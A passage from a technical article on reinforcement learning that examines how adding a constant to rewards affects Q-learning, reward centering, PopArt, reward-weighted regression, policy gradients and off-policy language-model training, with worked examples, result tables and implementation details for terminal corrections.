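| catch falling fruit | weighted sum of features | ±2, ±4 | 50 |
| catch falling fruit | deep Q-network | ±2, ±4 | 15 |

In the server task, an accepted job earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 and a rejected one earns 0, so the values contain a large offset even without a shift. After 80,000 steps, the largest Q-values in the states that the agent had recently visited had these average sizes:

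| γ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary Q-learning | 4.8 | 13.0 | 26.6 | 267.9 | 1,434.5 |
| centered Q-learning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The uncentered values grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) up to γ = 0.99, as the decomposition predicts. At γ = 0.999, the same pattern would give about 2,700, so the agent had probably learned only about half of the offset by the end of training.

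Without centering, the agent earned less at high discount factors over a wide range of learning rates, but with centering its performance kept improving up to γ = 1 for many values of η. In the puck and pendulum tasks, raising γ improved the uncentered agents' performance at first and then reduced it. The uncentered deep Q-network's performance on the pendulum fell once γ rose above 0.9.

The fruit task shows the effect of the constant more directly. The agent earned 1 for a catch, −1 for a miss and 0 on all other steps. With these rewards, and with values estimated as a weighted sum of features, uncentered Q-learning did well even at high discount factors (γ). When −2 was added to every reward, the uncentered version's performance varied greatly with γ, while the centered version did well at every γ.

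In all four tasks, adding a constant substantially changed how fast uncentered agents learned but made little difference to centered ones. The initial value estimates were at or near 0, so the constants also made them optimistic or pessimistic, which affects exploration. The experiments therefore measure the combined effect of changed exploration and harder value estimation, and centering reduces both.

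For each plotted curve, Naik and colleagues chose the best learning rate for ordinary Q-learning and the best learning rate at one fixed η for the centered version, so centering did not get an advantage from extra tuning.

### Larger networks and a constant of 100

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* tested five algorithms (PPO, TD3, deep Q-learning, DDPG and SAC) on 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. Like TD3, DDPG and SAC train a policy network with the help of Q-networks.

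In five of the robot tasks, a fall or a flip returns the robot to its starting position. The program treats this as an ordinary transition with a penalty of 10, so the task never ends and a constant cannot make falling more or less attractive. The table shows how much final performance on these tasks changed when every reward rose by 100, first without centering and then with it. A change of −100% means the agent did no better than one acting at random.

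| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −93%, +2% | −96%, +4% | −55%, 0% | −70%, +4% |
| Ant | −137%, −3% | −126%, +5% | −85%, −2% | −63%, +1% |
| Hopper | −54%, −1% | −70%, −3% | −21%, 0% | −28%, +1% |
| Humanoid | −106%, −3% | −132%, −8% | −114%, −3% | −46%, −2% |
| Walker2d | −50%, −5% | −69%, +5% | −44%, −5% | −44%, +3% |

This test is severe because the robots normally receive rewards of about 3 to 15 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the constant adds 10,000 to every value.

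Subtracting 100 from every reward also greatly reduced performance, but in all five tasks it hurt DDPG and TD3 less than adding 100 did. On HalfCheetah, for example, DDPG's performance fell by 46% with the negative constant and 93% with the positive one. Values of equal size would be equally hard to learn, so the difference probably comes from exploration, which a positive constant discourages.

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 had similar effects. On Humanoid, uncentered DDPG lost 75% of its performance and centered DDPG lost 3%. Centering helped much less in tasks without resets, where none of the algorithms reliably learned to control the harder robots. On a modified Ant without resets, raising γ reduced TD3's performance by 60% without centering and 66% with it. High discount factors can evidently cause problems unrelated to the offset.

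Centering also improved performance without any added constant, but a few tasks account for much of the average gain on the 15 robot tasks:

| Algorithm | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% |
| SAC | 158% | 3% |
| PPO | 9% | 4% |

SAC's mean includes a gain of 2,273% on Swimmer, where the uncentered version learned almost nothing. Without Swimmer, its mean gain was 7%. On the Atari games, the mean gains were 11% for deep Q-learning, 22% for SAC and 19% for PPO.

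However, centering lowered PPO's score on the game *Seaquest* by 14%, SAC's score on a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up by 7%, and deep Q-learning's score on *Breakout* by 2%. The paper still concludes that centering improved or maintained performance everywhere, presumably because these losses were not statistically significant with ten runs.

The smaller gains are uncertain too. The paper reports each algorithm's best result over all the settings tested. With centering, 15 combinations of γ and the step size for b were tested, but only two values of γ were tested without it, so centering had more chances to produce a good score by luck.

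The paper also compared the two forms of centering with a third, which subtracts the average Q-value of a fixed batch of states and actions. This third form lowered deep Q-learning's score by 31% on *Breakout* and 38% on *Pong*. The simple running average gave deep Q-learning a mean gain of 9%, although in theory it measures the policies that collected the data rather than the learned ones. The two were probably similar enough for the difference not to matter.

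*Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a large benefit from centering rewards when a network evaluates one fixed policy on the pendulum. The largest remaining error across 1,000 test states was 0.04 to 0.07 with centered rewards and 0.56 to 0.61 with raw ones. This is weak evidence about discounted learning, because the method uses average rewards instead of discounted ones and subtracting the average is part of its definition.

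### Estimating the average with a neural network

When values are stored in a table, each update changes an entry by exactly αδ, so b moves in step with the values. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, point out that this is no longer true with a network. If the estimate is a weighted sum of features x, one update changes it by αδ|x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared features. With |x|² = 10, the estimate changes by ten times the amount assumed in the rule for b. Training on batches and adding more layers can widen the mismatch.

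The resulting errors in b add up over time, and b is part of every target. Rojas and Lee found that in a related method without discounting, the estimate of the average reward sometimes diverged on *Breakout*.

Their remedy is to replace δ in the update of b with a measure of how much the predictions actually changed. After changing the weights, the program compares the new and old predictions for the batch and divides the average change by α. This kept the estimate much more stable on *Breakout*. Over eight runs on *Pong*, deep Q-learning with reward centering also scored higher with the new rule. The usual rule was stable on *Pong* too, so the problem does not arise in every task.

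### Turning an episodic task into a continuing one

Naik and colleagues recommend centering only for continuing tasks, because in the grid it would turn every reward of −1 into 0. The terminal correction of De Asis and colleagues lets centering be used in episodic tasks too. *ProRL* (2026) deliberately omits the correction, because with it the recommendation system could get more reward just by making its sequences of recommendations longer.

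In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) instead changed the tasks so that they never end. When the hopping robot falls, it returns to its starting position and the task continues. Trained on the original rewards, SAC with a running-average form of centering learned to dive forward, fall and start again. The alive bonus of 1 no longer discouraged falling, because the robot received it on almost every step whether it fell or not.

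Farrahi and Mahmood therefore removed the bonus and subtracted 500 for each fall. The continuing version then performed as well as ordinary SAC and was less sensitive to γ, particularly when γ was near 1. Centering may not be the only cause, since the rewards and the treatment of falls also changed.

### Normalizing the targets with PopArt

PopArt normalizes the targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced it because large targets cause disproportionately large updates. Doubling the targets doubles both the errors and the ideal weights in the last layer. Updates to earlier layers depend on the product of the two, so they quadruple.

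PopArt keeps running estimates of the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. It recovers a Q-value from the network's output g by computing σg + μ.

Changing μ or σ would alter every recovered Q-value, so PopArt adjusts the last layer to compensate. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and the network outputs 3. If μ rises to 100 and σ to 2, the adjusted layer outputs (3 − 100)/2 = −48.5, and the recovered value is still 2 × (−48.5) + 100 = 3. In a test where a very large target appeared once every 1,000 examples, PopArt learned much better than normalization without this adjustment, which spoiled the predictions for ordinary examples after each large one.

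On 57 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues used PopArt instead of the usual clipping of rewards to between −1 and 1. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean of 34%. Without clipping, the agent could tell large rewards from small ones, so in *Ms. Pac-Man* it learned to hunt ghosts. In *Time Pilot*, pursuing large rewards led to a lower score.

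These experiments concern the scale of the rewards, as does a more recent one. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in a fruit-catching task by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and trained 12 agents per setting. At 1,000, PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996. At 0.001, the agents did not learn with or without PopArt. At 1, the score was slightly lower with PopArt (0.975) than without it (0.993).

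Adam, a widely used training method, reduces the effect of scale by dividing each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam seemed to cancel much of the difference in scale between Atari games. But this division does not remove an offset.

PopArt subtracts the offset only after it appears in the targets. Suppose c = 1, γ = 0.99 and all recovered Q-values start at 0. The offset in the targets is 1 at first, then 1.99, and it continues to grow towards 100. PopArt makes each set of targets easier to fit, but the gap between the offset in the recovered values and 100 still shrinks only by a factor of γ per target update, so it takes about 69 updates to halve. Reward centering shortens this process by removing most of the offset from the targets. This may partly explain why PopArt helped less than centering in the experiments of De Asis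 and colleagues.

Running statistics can also lag when the policy improves and returns change. *K-Score* (2026) replaces them with a Kalman filter, which treats each observed return as a noisy measurement of a changing quantity. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains two cooperating policies and keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for each, because their returns differ in size even though they share the task's reward.

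Normalizing value targets is safe in tasks that end if the program converts the network's outputs back to the original scale before bootstrapping and sets the value after termination to 0 on that scale. If it sets the normalized output to 0, termination has a value equal to the mean μ, and the agent may learn to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

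## Which methods need non-negative rewards, and what does the shift cost them?

A few methods require non-negative rewards, but Q-learning does not benefit from them. Policy gradient methods accept rewards of either sign, but adding a constant can still make their updates noisier or change what they learn.

### Reward-weighted regression

For a single decision, reward-weighted regression updates the probability of each action a like this:

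new probability of a = old probability of a × reward of a / average reward

Dividing by the average reward under the old policy makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The method builds on 1997 work by Dayan and Hinton. Peters and Schaal developed it for robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007) and required strictly positive rewards.

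Suppose two actions have rewards of −1 and +1 and start with equal probabilities. The average reward is 0, so the formula divides by zero. After adding c to both rewards, the better action's new probability is (c + 1)/(2c). The table also shows how many updates that action needs to reach a probability of at least 0.99.

| c | Probability after one update | Updates to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
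| 2 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 230 |

The smallest allowed constant gives the fastest learning, but it is risky when rewards are random. Suppose one lever gives a reward of −1 or 3 with equal chance, and another always gives 0. The first lever is better on average, and the usual choice is the smallest allowed constant, c = 1. If the agent tries each lever once and the first gives −1, that lever's weight is −1 + 1 = 0. Its probability drops to 0, so the agent never pulls it again. With c = 2, the weights would be 1 and 2, and the better lever would keep a probability of one third.

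In tasks with a sequence of decisions, the Q-value replaces the reward. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that the policy then converges to an optimal one. The proof assumes strictly positive rewards, exact Q-values, no function approximation and a starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

A step in the proof shows why adding a constant slows learning. If the agent uses the new policy for one decision and the old one afterwards, its expected return rises by the variance of the Q-values divided by their average, both under the old policy. Adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged but raises the average, so the gain shrinks. In the two-action example, the variance is 1 and the average is c, so the first update gains 0.5 with c = 2 and only 0.1 with c = 10.

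The discount factor makes this worse, because a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value. In the two rooms with γ = 0.9, the rewards are strictly positive when c is above 2. With c = 3, the Q-values are eventually 35.3 for staying in the cold room and 37 for walking to the warm one. Each update then multiplies the odds of staying by 35.3/37, so the odds halve about every 15 updates. With c = 10, the Q-values are 105.3 and 107, and halving the odds takes about 43 updates.

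Štrupl and colleagues mention this slowdown and note that Dayan and Hinton had also observed it. They ran their own test on a grid with four rooms and γ = 0.9. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, where it then stayed forever, and 0.001 on every other step, including those spent at the goal. The 0.001 reward met the theorem's condition while adding at most 0.01 to any value, and learning converged smoothly over 100 runs.

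### An exponential avoids the slowdown but can change the task

The rewards in Peters and Schaal's robot task had no lower limit, so no constant could make them all positive. They used an exponential function of the reward instead and adjusted its steepness during learning. In a small example, this adjustment made learning about four times as fast.

With exponential weights, adding a constant c to every reward has no effect on single decisions. Since e^(r + c) = e^c × e^r, every weight is multiplied by e^c, which cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities.

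But exponentiating rewards can change which action is best when the rewards are random. Štrupl and colleagues give an example with two levers. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. Replacing each reward r with 3^r raises the averages to 3 for the first lever and 11/3 for the second, so the worse lever now has the higher average. Adding 1 to every reward would give averages of 2 and 5/3, which preserves their order.

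### Logarithmic Q-learning splits rewards by sign

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted value learning to work with low discount factors when rewards are rare. They blamed its poor performance on differences between actions that are much larger in some states than in others.

Suppose reaching a goal earns 1, all other steps earn 0 and γ = 0.9. Wasting a step lowers the return by 0.1 when the agent is one step from the goal, but by only about 0.0005 when it is 51 steps away. Taking logarithms makes both differences about 0.105. The method therefore stores ln(x + γᵏ) instead of each value x, where the small number γᵏ keeps the logarithm finite when x is 0.

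This method needs non-negative values, but shifting the rewards to get them would defeat its purpose. A corrected shift of 1 would raise every value by 10, and the two differences in the logarithms would then be about 0.009 and 0.00005, almost as uneven as before.

The method instead learns two estimates, one from the positive rewards and one from the sizes of the negative rewards. Both are non-negative, and subtracting the second from the first gives the ordinary Q-value. Because the method adds nothing to the rewards, termination is still worth 0 and the best policy stays the same, but the method has to learn a second set of estimates.

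van Seijen and colleagues also tested whether larger values by themselves make learning harder. On a chain of 50 states, they used extra rewards to raise all action values by 100, which made no significant difference to performance. Their program updated every action in every state equally often, which reduces the uneven learning that makes an offset harmful.

### Control as inference needs rewards of 0 or below

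*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) treats choosing actions as a probabilistic inference problem. Each step has an imaginary yes-or-no event called "optimality", which happens with probability e^r, where r is the reward. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no reward can be above 0. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward meets this condition, whereas the usual shift adds a constant to make rewards non-negative.

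The method then computes how likely each action is, given that the event happened on every step. It weights each sequence of states and actions by its probability in the environment times e^(total reward). Levine's derivation uses a fixed number of steps T, so adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every weight by e^(cT), which cancels when the weights are normalized. In that case, the sign of the rewards affects only the interpretation, not the resulting policy.

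If sequences vary in length, the constant no longer cancels. Subtracting 1 from every reward multiplies the weight of a six-step route by e^−6 and that of a ten-step route by e^−10, so the weight of the shorter route relative to the longer one rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

These methods maximise reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Entropy can act much like a positive constant added to every reward. In the grid, a random choice among four moves has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. With a reward of −1 per step, wandering at random therefore earns a net of about 0.39 per step, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the goal even though every reward is negative. Subtracting ln 4 from every reward would remove this incentive.

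Levine warns that the basic derivation also favours risky actions when outcomes are random, because it averages exponentials of returns. This is the same flaw as in the example with 3^r. A modified version of the inference problem avoids it.

### In policy gradients, a constant can add noise

A policy gradient method adjusts the weights of a policy directly. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, the agent runs an episode and then changes the weights in proportion to

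return × ∇ log π

Here π is the probability the policy gave to the actions taken, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises it fastest. A positive return makes those actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a reward shift adds the same amount K to the return of every episode. The expected update then changes by K times the average of ∇ log π. If the episodes come from the current policy, this average is zero:

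E[∇ log π] = Σ π × (∇π/π) = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible episodes always add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every episode's return doesn't change the expected update. The shift does this if every episode has the same length, or if the only reward comes at the end and the shift applies only to that reward.

The shift still changes individual updates. In the earlier example of two actions with rewards of −1 and +1, suppose the policy has one weight, the log-odds of choosing the better action. When both actions are equally likely, ∇ log π is 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one.

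| c | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

With c = 10, each time the agent tries the worse action, the update makes that action more likely. The average update still favors the better action, but only because that action's updates are larger. To estimate the average update with a standard error of 0.05, the agent needs 100 samples with c = 1 and 10,000 with c = 10.

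The usual remedy is a baseline, a number that the program subtracts from the return before the update. Subtracting the average reward makes every row of the table identical to the first. According to *BASIS* (2026), under suitable conditions, the baseline that minimises the noise is the expected return from the current state. A network that has to learn this baseline must also learn the offset, which takes time, as with Q-values.

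When episodes vary in length, a baseline does not cancel a constant c added to every reward. Without discounting, the constant adds cN to the return of an N-step episode, so the expected update gains c times the gradient of the expected length. Subtracting the average return removes c times the average length, but longer-than-average episodes still get a bonus if c is positive.

### Scoring a language model's answers

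When a policy gradient method trains a language model, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to an answer. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Suppose three of eight answers are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.375, so the correct answers get 0.625 and the wrong ones get −0.375. Adding 1 to every reward raises the mean to 1.375 and leaves these values unchanged. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of −1 and +1 would give the same updates as 0 and 1.

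Adding a constant to the reward for every token is different, because longer answers get a larger total. Suppose a correct answer has 300 tokens and a reward of 1, a wrong one has 1,500 tokens and a reward of 0, and each token adds 0.001. The rewards become 1.3 and 1.5. After subtracting the mean of 1.4, the correct answer gets −0.1 and the wrong one 0.1, so training favours the wrong answer. This happens for any constant above 1/1,200, or about 0.0008 per token. A negative constant would favour short answers.

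### Learning from an older model's answers

Producing answers takes a lot of computing time, so training programs often reuse answers from an older copy of the model, which is called off-policy training. The average of ∇ log π over those answers is generally not zero, because it points towards imitating the older model. Adding K to every reward therefore adds K times an imitation update, unless a baseline removes K first.

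Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect with updates proportional to (r − V)∇ log π, where V is an adjustable baseline. Adding c to every reward is equivalent to lowering V by c. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the model learns only from correct answers when V = 0 and only from wrong ones when V = 1. In on-policy training, where the current model writes the answers, both choices give the same expected update.

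They worked out where this training ends up if the model is a simple table of probabilities and the old policy stays fixed. When V is below the lowest reward, each answer's final probability is

old probability × (r − V) / (average reward − V)

This is exactly one step of reward-weighted regression with c = −V. As V rises above the lowest reward, more answers can end up with probability 0. Once V reaches the old policy's average reward, usually only one answer has a nonzero probability.

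For example, suppose the old policy gives a good answer worth 0.8 half of the time, the best answer, worth 1, 10% of the time, and a wrong answer worth 0 the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.5. The theorem gives these final policies:

| V | Good answer | Best answer | Wrong answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60% | 13% | 27% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.81 |
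| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

If each final policy supplies the answers for another round of training, the best answer becomes more common than the good one after 8 rounds with V = 0 and after 16 with V = −1. With V = 0.4, the best answer has already disappeared and can never return. Arnal and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds in general. The average reward never falls between rounds if V starts below the old policy's average, but the policy reaches the best reward only if V is low enough, and a very low V slows progress.

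The first test of the theory used a 100-armed bandit on which the old policy earned about 0.54 on average. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or below. With baselines at or above the average, the policy got stuck on a single arm.

### The language model experiments

Arnal and colleagues then trained three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights on maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An older copy of the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and they replaced this copy with the current model every 250 training steps. The baseline was the group's mean reward plus an offset δV. Subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to the rewards, so only δV had an effect.

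Accuracy on the training problems tended to improve as δV rose towards 0 from below, but at 0 or above it eventually collapsed, and it collapsed sooner when δV was larger. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, all seven runs with δV = 0 collapsed, while the seven with δV = −0.1 were more stable. The paper tentatively recommends −0.1, which is equivalent to −0.05 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

The danger comes from repeatedly training on wrong answers that the current model no longer gives. In on-policy training, these answers disappear from the data as they become unlikely. When an older model generates the data, they keep appearing, and each update lowers their probabilities further. A lower baseline weakens these updates and strengthens the ones that make correct answers more likely.

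*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports the recommended offset as 0.01 and adds it to the baseline. The sign is wrong, because raising the baseline gives wrong answers more weight.

### Results from 2026

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give a theoretical reason for lowering the baseline. They show that the added imitation acts as pessimism about answers the data do not cover. Their guarantee without the offset requires the old answers to cover everything any candidate policy might write, whereas with the offset the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Sun and colleagues hoped for a similar effect from positive shifts in offline Q-learning, but their method relied on the values a network assigns to unfamiliar actions rather than on an explicit imitation term in the update.

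The theory does not directly explain the experiments of Arnal and colleagues, because it assumes an extra penalty for moving away from a reference model. The theory's offset also shrinks as the amount of data grows. For 10,000 questions with eight answers each, it is about 0.004, much less than the recommended 0.1.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), an independent comparison, found a modest average benefit. It tested GRPO and the lowered-baseline method on seven sets of maths problems after off-policy training. The figures are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

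| Problems | GRPO | Lowered baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 63.3 | 58.8 |
| AIME24 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| AIME25 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
| MATH500 | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| Olympiad | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| average | 46.4 | 48.4 |

The lowered baseline did better on four sets and worse on three. GRPO differs from the other method in more than its baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the offset.

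Subtracting the group mean may not keep off-policy training balanced either. The adjusted rewards in a group add up to zero, but *ASymPO* (2026) points out that their contributions to the training loss also depend on each answer's probability under the current model. If the wrong answers are much less probable than the correct ones, the contributions from correct and wrong answers no longer cancel.

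Importance weighting multiplies each answer's update by the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. This removes the constant's effect on the expected update because the weighted average of ∇ log π is zero again, provided that the old model could have written every answer the current one might write. But the weights can become very large for long answers. If the current model makes each token 1% more likely than the old one did, the weight for a 1,000-token answer is about 21,000.

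## How should a deep Q-learning system handle a constant shift?

Deep Q-learning works with rewards of either sign, so the simplest choice is not to shift them. Widely used programs rescale rewards without moving zero. If another part of the system needs a shift, the program has to correct the target at termination and change several other settings.

### Clipping keeps zero in place

Mnih and colleagues replaced each Atari reward with its sign, so every reward was −1, 0 or 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* notes that other Atari agents train this way, although researchers measure the agents' performance with the original rewards.

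Clipping preserves the sign of each reward and leaves a reward of 0 unchanged, so ending an episode is still worth the same as receiving rewards of 0 forever. A reward shift breaks that equality unless it includes the terminal correction.

Clipping loses the size of the rewards, which can change the best policy. Suppose an agent can accept a reward of −1 now to get 10 on the next step, or do nothing for 0. With γ = 0.9, the first option is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Clipping reduces the 10 to 1, so the same option is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, and doing nothing becomes the better choice.

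Shifting before clipping loses even more information. If the rewards are −5, 0 and 5, the usual shift adds 5 to make them 0, 5 and 10, and clipping then turns them into 0, 1 and 1, so the agent can no longer tell a neutral event from a good one. Clipping also destroys the terminal correction, cutting the extra 100 on the last step to 1 when γ = 0.99 and c = 1. A program that needs both should clip first and then shift.

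### Library normalisers divide but do not subtract

Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, has an optional reward normaliser. It keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards, R ← γR + r, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of R. It then limits the result to between −10 and 10. Gymnasium has a similar normaliser without the limits, and neither subtracts the mean.

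A comment in Gymnasium's code points to a discussion about OpenAI Baselines, an older library, for the reason not to subtract the mean. Lightrun's *Gamma in VecNormalize for rms updates* reproduces a 2018 Baselines discussion in which one contributor explains that subtracting the mean would change the task. If every reward is 1, the agent has a reason to stay alive, and subtracting the mean removes that reason by making every reward 0. The documentation of lagom, a smaller library, also warns against subtracting the mean.

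Dividing a reward by a positive number never changes its sign. In an example from the Gymnasium code, random actions in a version of Mountain Car earn an average of about −0.034 per step before normalising and −0.160 afterwards. The average is still negative, so the agent still has an incentive to end the episode early.

The Baselines contributor also explains why the normaliser uses the discounted sum of rewards instead of the rewards themselves. Rewards of 100, −101, 102 and −99 nearly cancel, so the returns are small, while a reward of 10 on every step leads to returns of about 1,000 at γ = 0.99. However, a comment in Gymnasium's code describes the use of the discounted sum as senseless and kept only for compatibility.

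Dividing by a standard deviation doesn't remove an offset, although the contributor is right that the size of the returns affects the network's training. If two actions are worth 105.0 and 105.1, dividing by 10 gives 10.50 and 10.51, and the gap is still about 0.1% of the value.

Adding a constant before the normaliser can also shrink the differences between good and bad rewards. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every episode lasts 200 steps. A constant of 1 adds 1 to R on the first step and 86.6 by the last, and this climb alone has a standard deviation of about 24. If R had a standard deviation of 1 before the shift and didn't depend on the time step, the normaliser now divides rewards by about 24 instead of 1, which makes those differences about 24 times smaller. In an endless task, R climbs only once, so the divisor eventually returns to about 1, but the offset of 100 stays in the values.

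### The corrected target

With the terminal correction derived earlier, the deep Q-learning target has two cases:

- y = r + c + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), if the task continues or a time limit cuts it off;
- y = r + c/(1 − γ), if the episode terminates.

Stable-Baselines3 computes its ordinary target as r + (1 − d) × γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where d is 1 after a termination and 0 after any other step, including one that a time limit cuts off. The easiest way to add a fixed shift c is to leave this formula unchanged and use an environment wrapper that adds c/(1 − γ) to the reward on a termination and c on every other step. The program should still log the original rewards, because shifted totals also depend on episode length.

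The correction depends only on Gymnasium's "terminated" signal, not on "truncated". Both can be true at once, for example when a robot falls on the last step before a time limit. The system should then use the termination target, because the robot could not have earned any reward after the fall.

According to *Vectorized Environments*, Stable-Baselines3 instead merges the termination and truncation signals into one, called "done", and sets a time-limit mark to true only if the episode was truncated without terminating. A learner should bootstrap whenever "done" is false or this mark is true.

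According to the same guide, a custom learner can also bootstrap from the wrong state after a truncation if it uses the state the library returns. The library restarts each environment automatically, so the state it returns with "done" is the first state of the next episode. It stores the real last state separately.

Saved replay buffers can also cause trouble. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm* includes a special case for buffers from versions before 2.1.0. If such a buffer has no record of time limits, the library treats every cut-off in it as a termination.

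### What happens when a program confuses the two endings

Suppose an endless task gives a reward of 0.1 per step, γ = 0.99, and the program restarts the task at a time limit. Every state has a value of 10 without a shift and 110 with c = 1. If the agent's estimates are already correct, the target at the time limit should equal these values. The table shows the targets that different programs compute.

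| Treatment of the time limit | No shift | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bootstrap (correct) | 10 | 110 |
| drop the next state's value | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| drop it and add the terminal correction | – | 100.1 |
| bootstrap and add the terminal correction | – | 209 |

Dropping the next state's value causes an error of 9.9 even without a shift, and the constant raises it to 108.9. The terminal correction brings the error back to 9.9 because it supplies the missing constants but not the missing original rewards. Keeping the next state's value and also adding the correction counts the later constants twice.

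These wrong targets mix with correct ones. Suppose all states look alike, one step in 200 hits the time limit, and the program drops the next state's value at those steps. The estimates then settle at about 73.6 instead of 110 with the shift, and at about 6.7 instead of 10 without it. In a real task the error varies between states because some occur mostly just before a cut-off, and the agent may learn to avoid those.

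The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real termination. The target contains the network's estimate for a state in which the agent never acts, so no update corrects that estimate directly. If a fallen robot looks much like a standing one, the network may output 110 for both, and the target then doesn't reflect the future reward lost by falling.

Three made-up transitions are enough to check the code. With r = 0.1, c = 1, γ = 0.99 and a highest next Q-value of 110, the target should be 110 for an ordinary step, 110 for a truncation and 100.1 for a termination.

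Pardo and colleagues measured the effect of confusing time limits with terminations, without any reward shift. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, staying put gave 0, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination always headed for the nearest goal, while one that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the more valuable goal from everywhere, even when it was more than three steps away.

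They also found that the mistake interferes with replay memory. How often an agent reaches the time limit changes as it learns, so old transitions misrepresent how often episodes end. In a grid with −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, tabular Q-learning got much worse as the memory grew. Bootstrapping at the limit made learning faster, and the size of the memory then had almost no effect. The −1 penalty probably made the mistake more harmful, since a false termination looks like an escape from all later penalties.

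When the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues gave the agent the remaining time as an extra input. Their hopping robot learned to gain distance by throwing itself forward just before the end. If some episodes in such a task can end sooner, the terminal correction for those endings is also needed when time runs out.

### Critics with a fixed range of values

Some versions of deep Q-learning predict probabilities instead of a single number. C51 assigns a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced returns, usually from −10 to 10 for Atari games. HL-Gauss spreads each target over neighbouring bins of a fixed range and trains the network to predict the resulting probabilities. In both methods, the Q-value is the probability-weighted average of the possible values.

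With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, every value in an endless task rises by 100, so a range of −10 to 10 has to become 90 to 110. If the range isn't moved, every target falls above it and ends up in the highest bin. The network then learns to predict 10 for every action, so the agent can't tell the actions apart. The program reports no error, and the training loss may even be very low.

If the range does move by k = c/(1 − γ), the shift has no effect on learning at all. A possible return z in the old range becomes z + k in the new one, and its target becomes

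r + c + γ(z + k) = r + γz + k

This is the old target moved by k, so it falls in the same place relative to the bins. With the terminal correction, the target at the end of an episode also moves by k. A network with the same starting weights then predicts the same probabilities and prefers the same actions, so the shift no longer affects even exploration.

A plain shift is harder to accommodate in a task that ends, because values rise by only 1 just before the end of an episode but by up to 100 elsewhere. The range may therefore have to run from −9 to 110. With 51 points, the spacing between them grows from 0.4 to about 2.4, which makes small differences between actions harder to represent.

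### n-step returns

Many agents use several real rewards before they bootstrap. With n steps, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ maxₐ′ Q(sₙ, a′)

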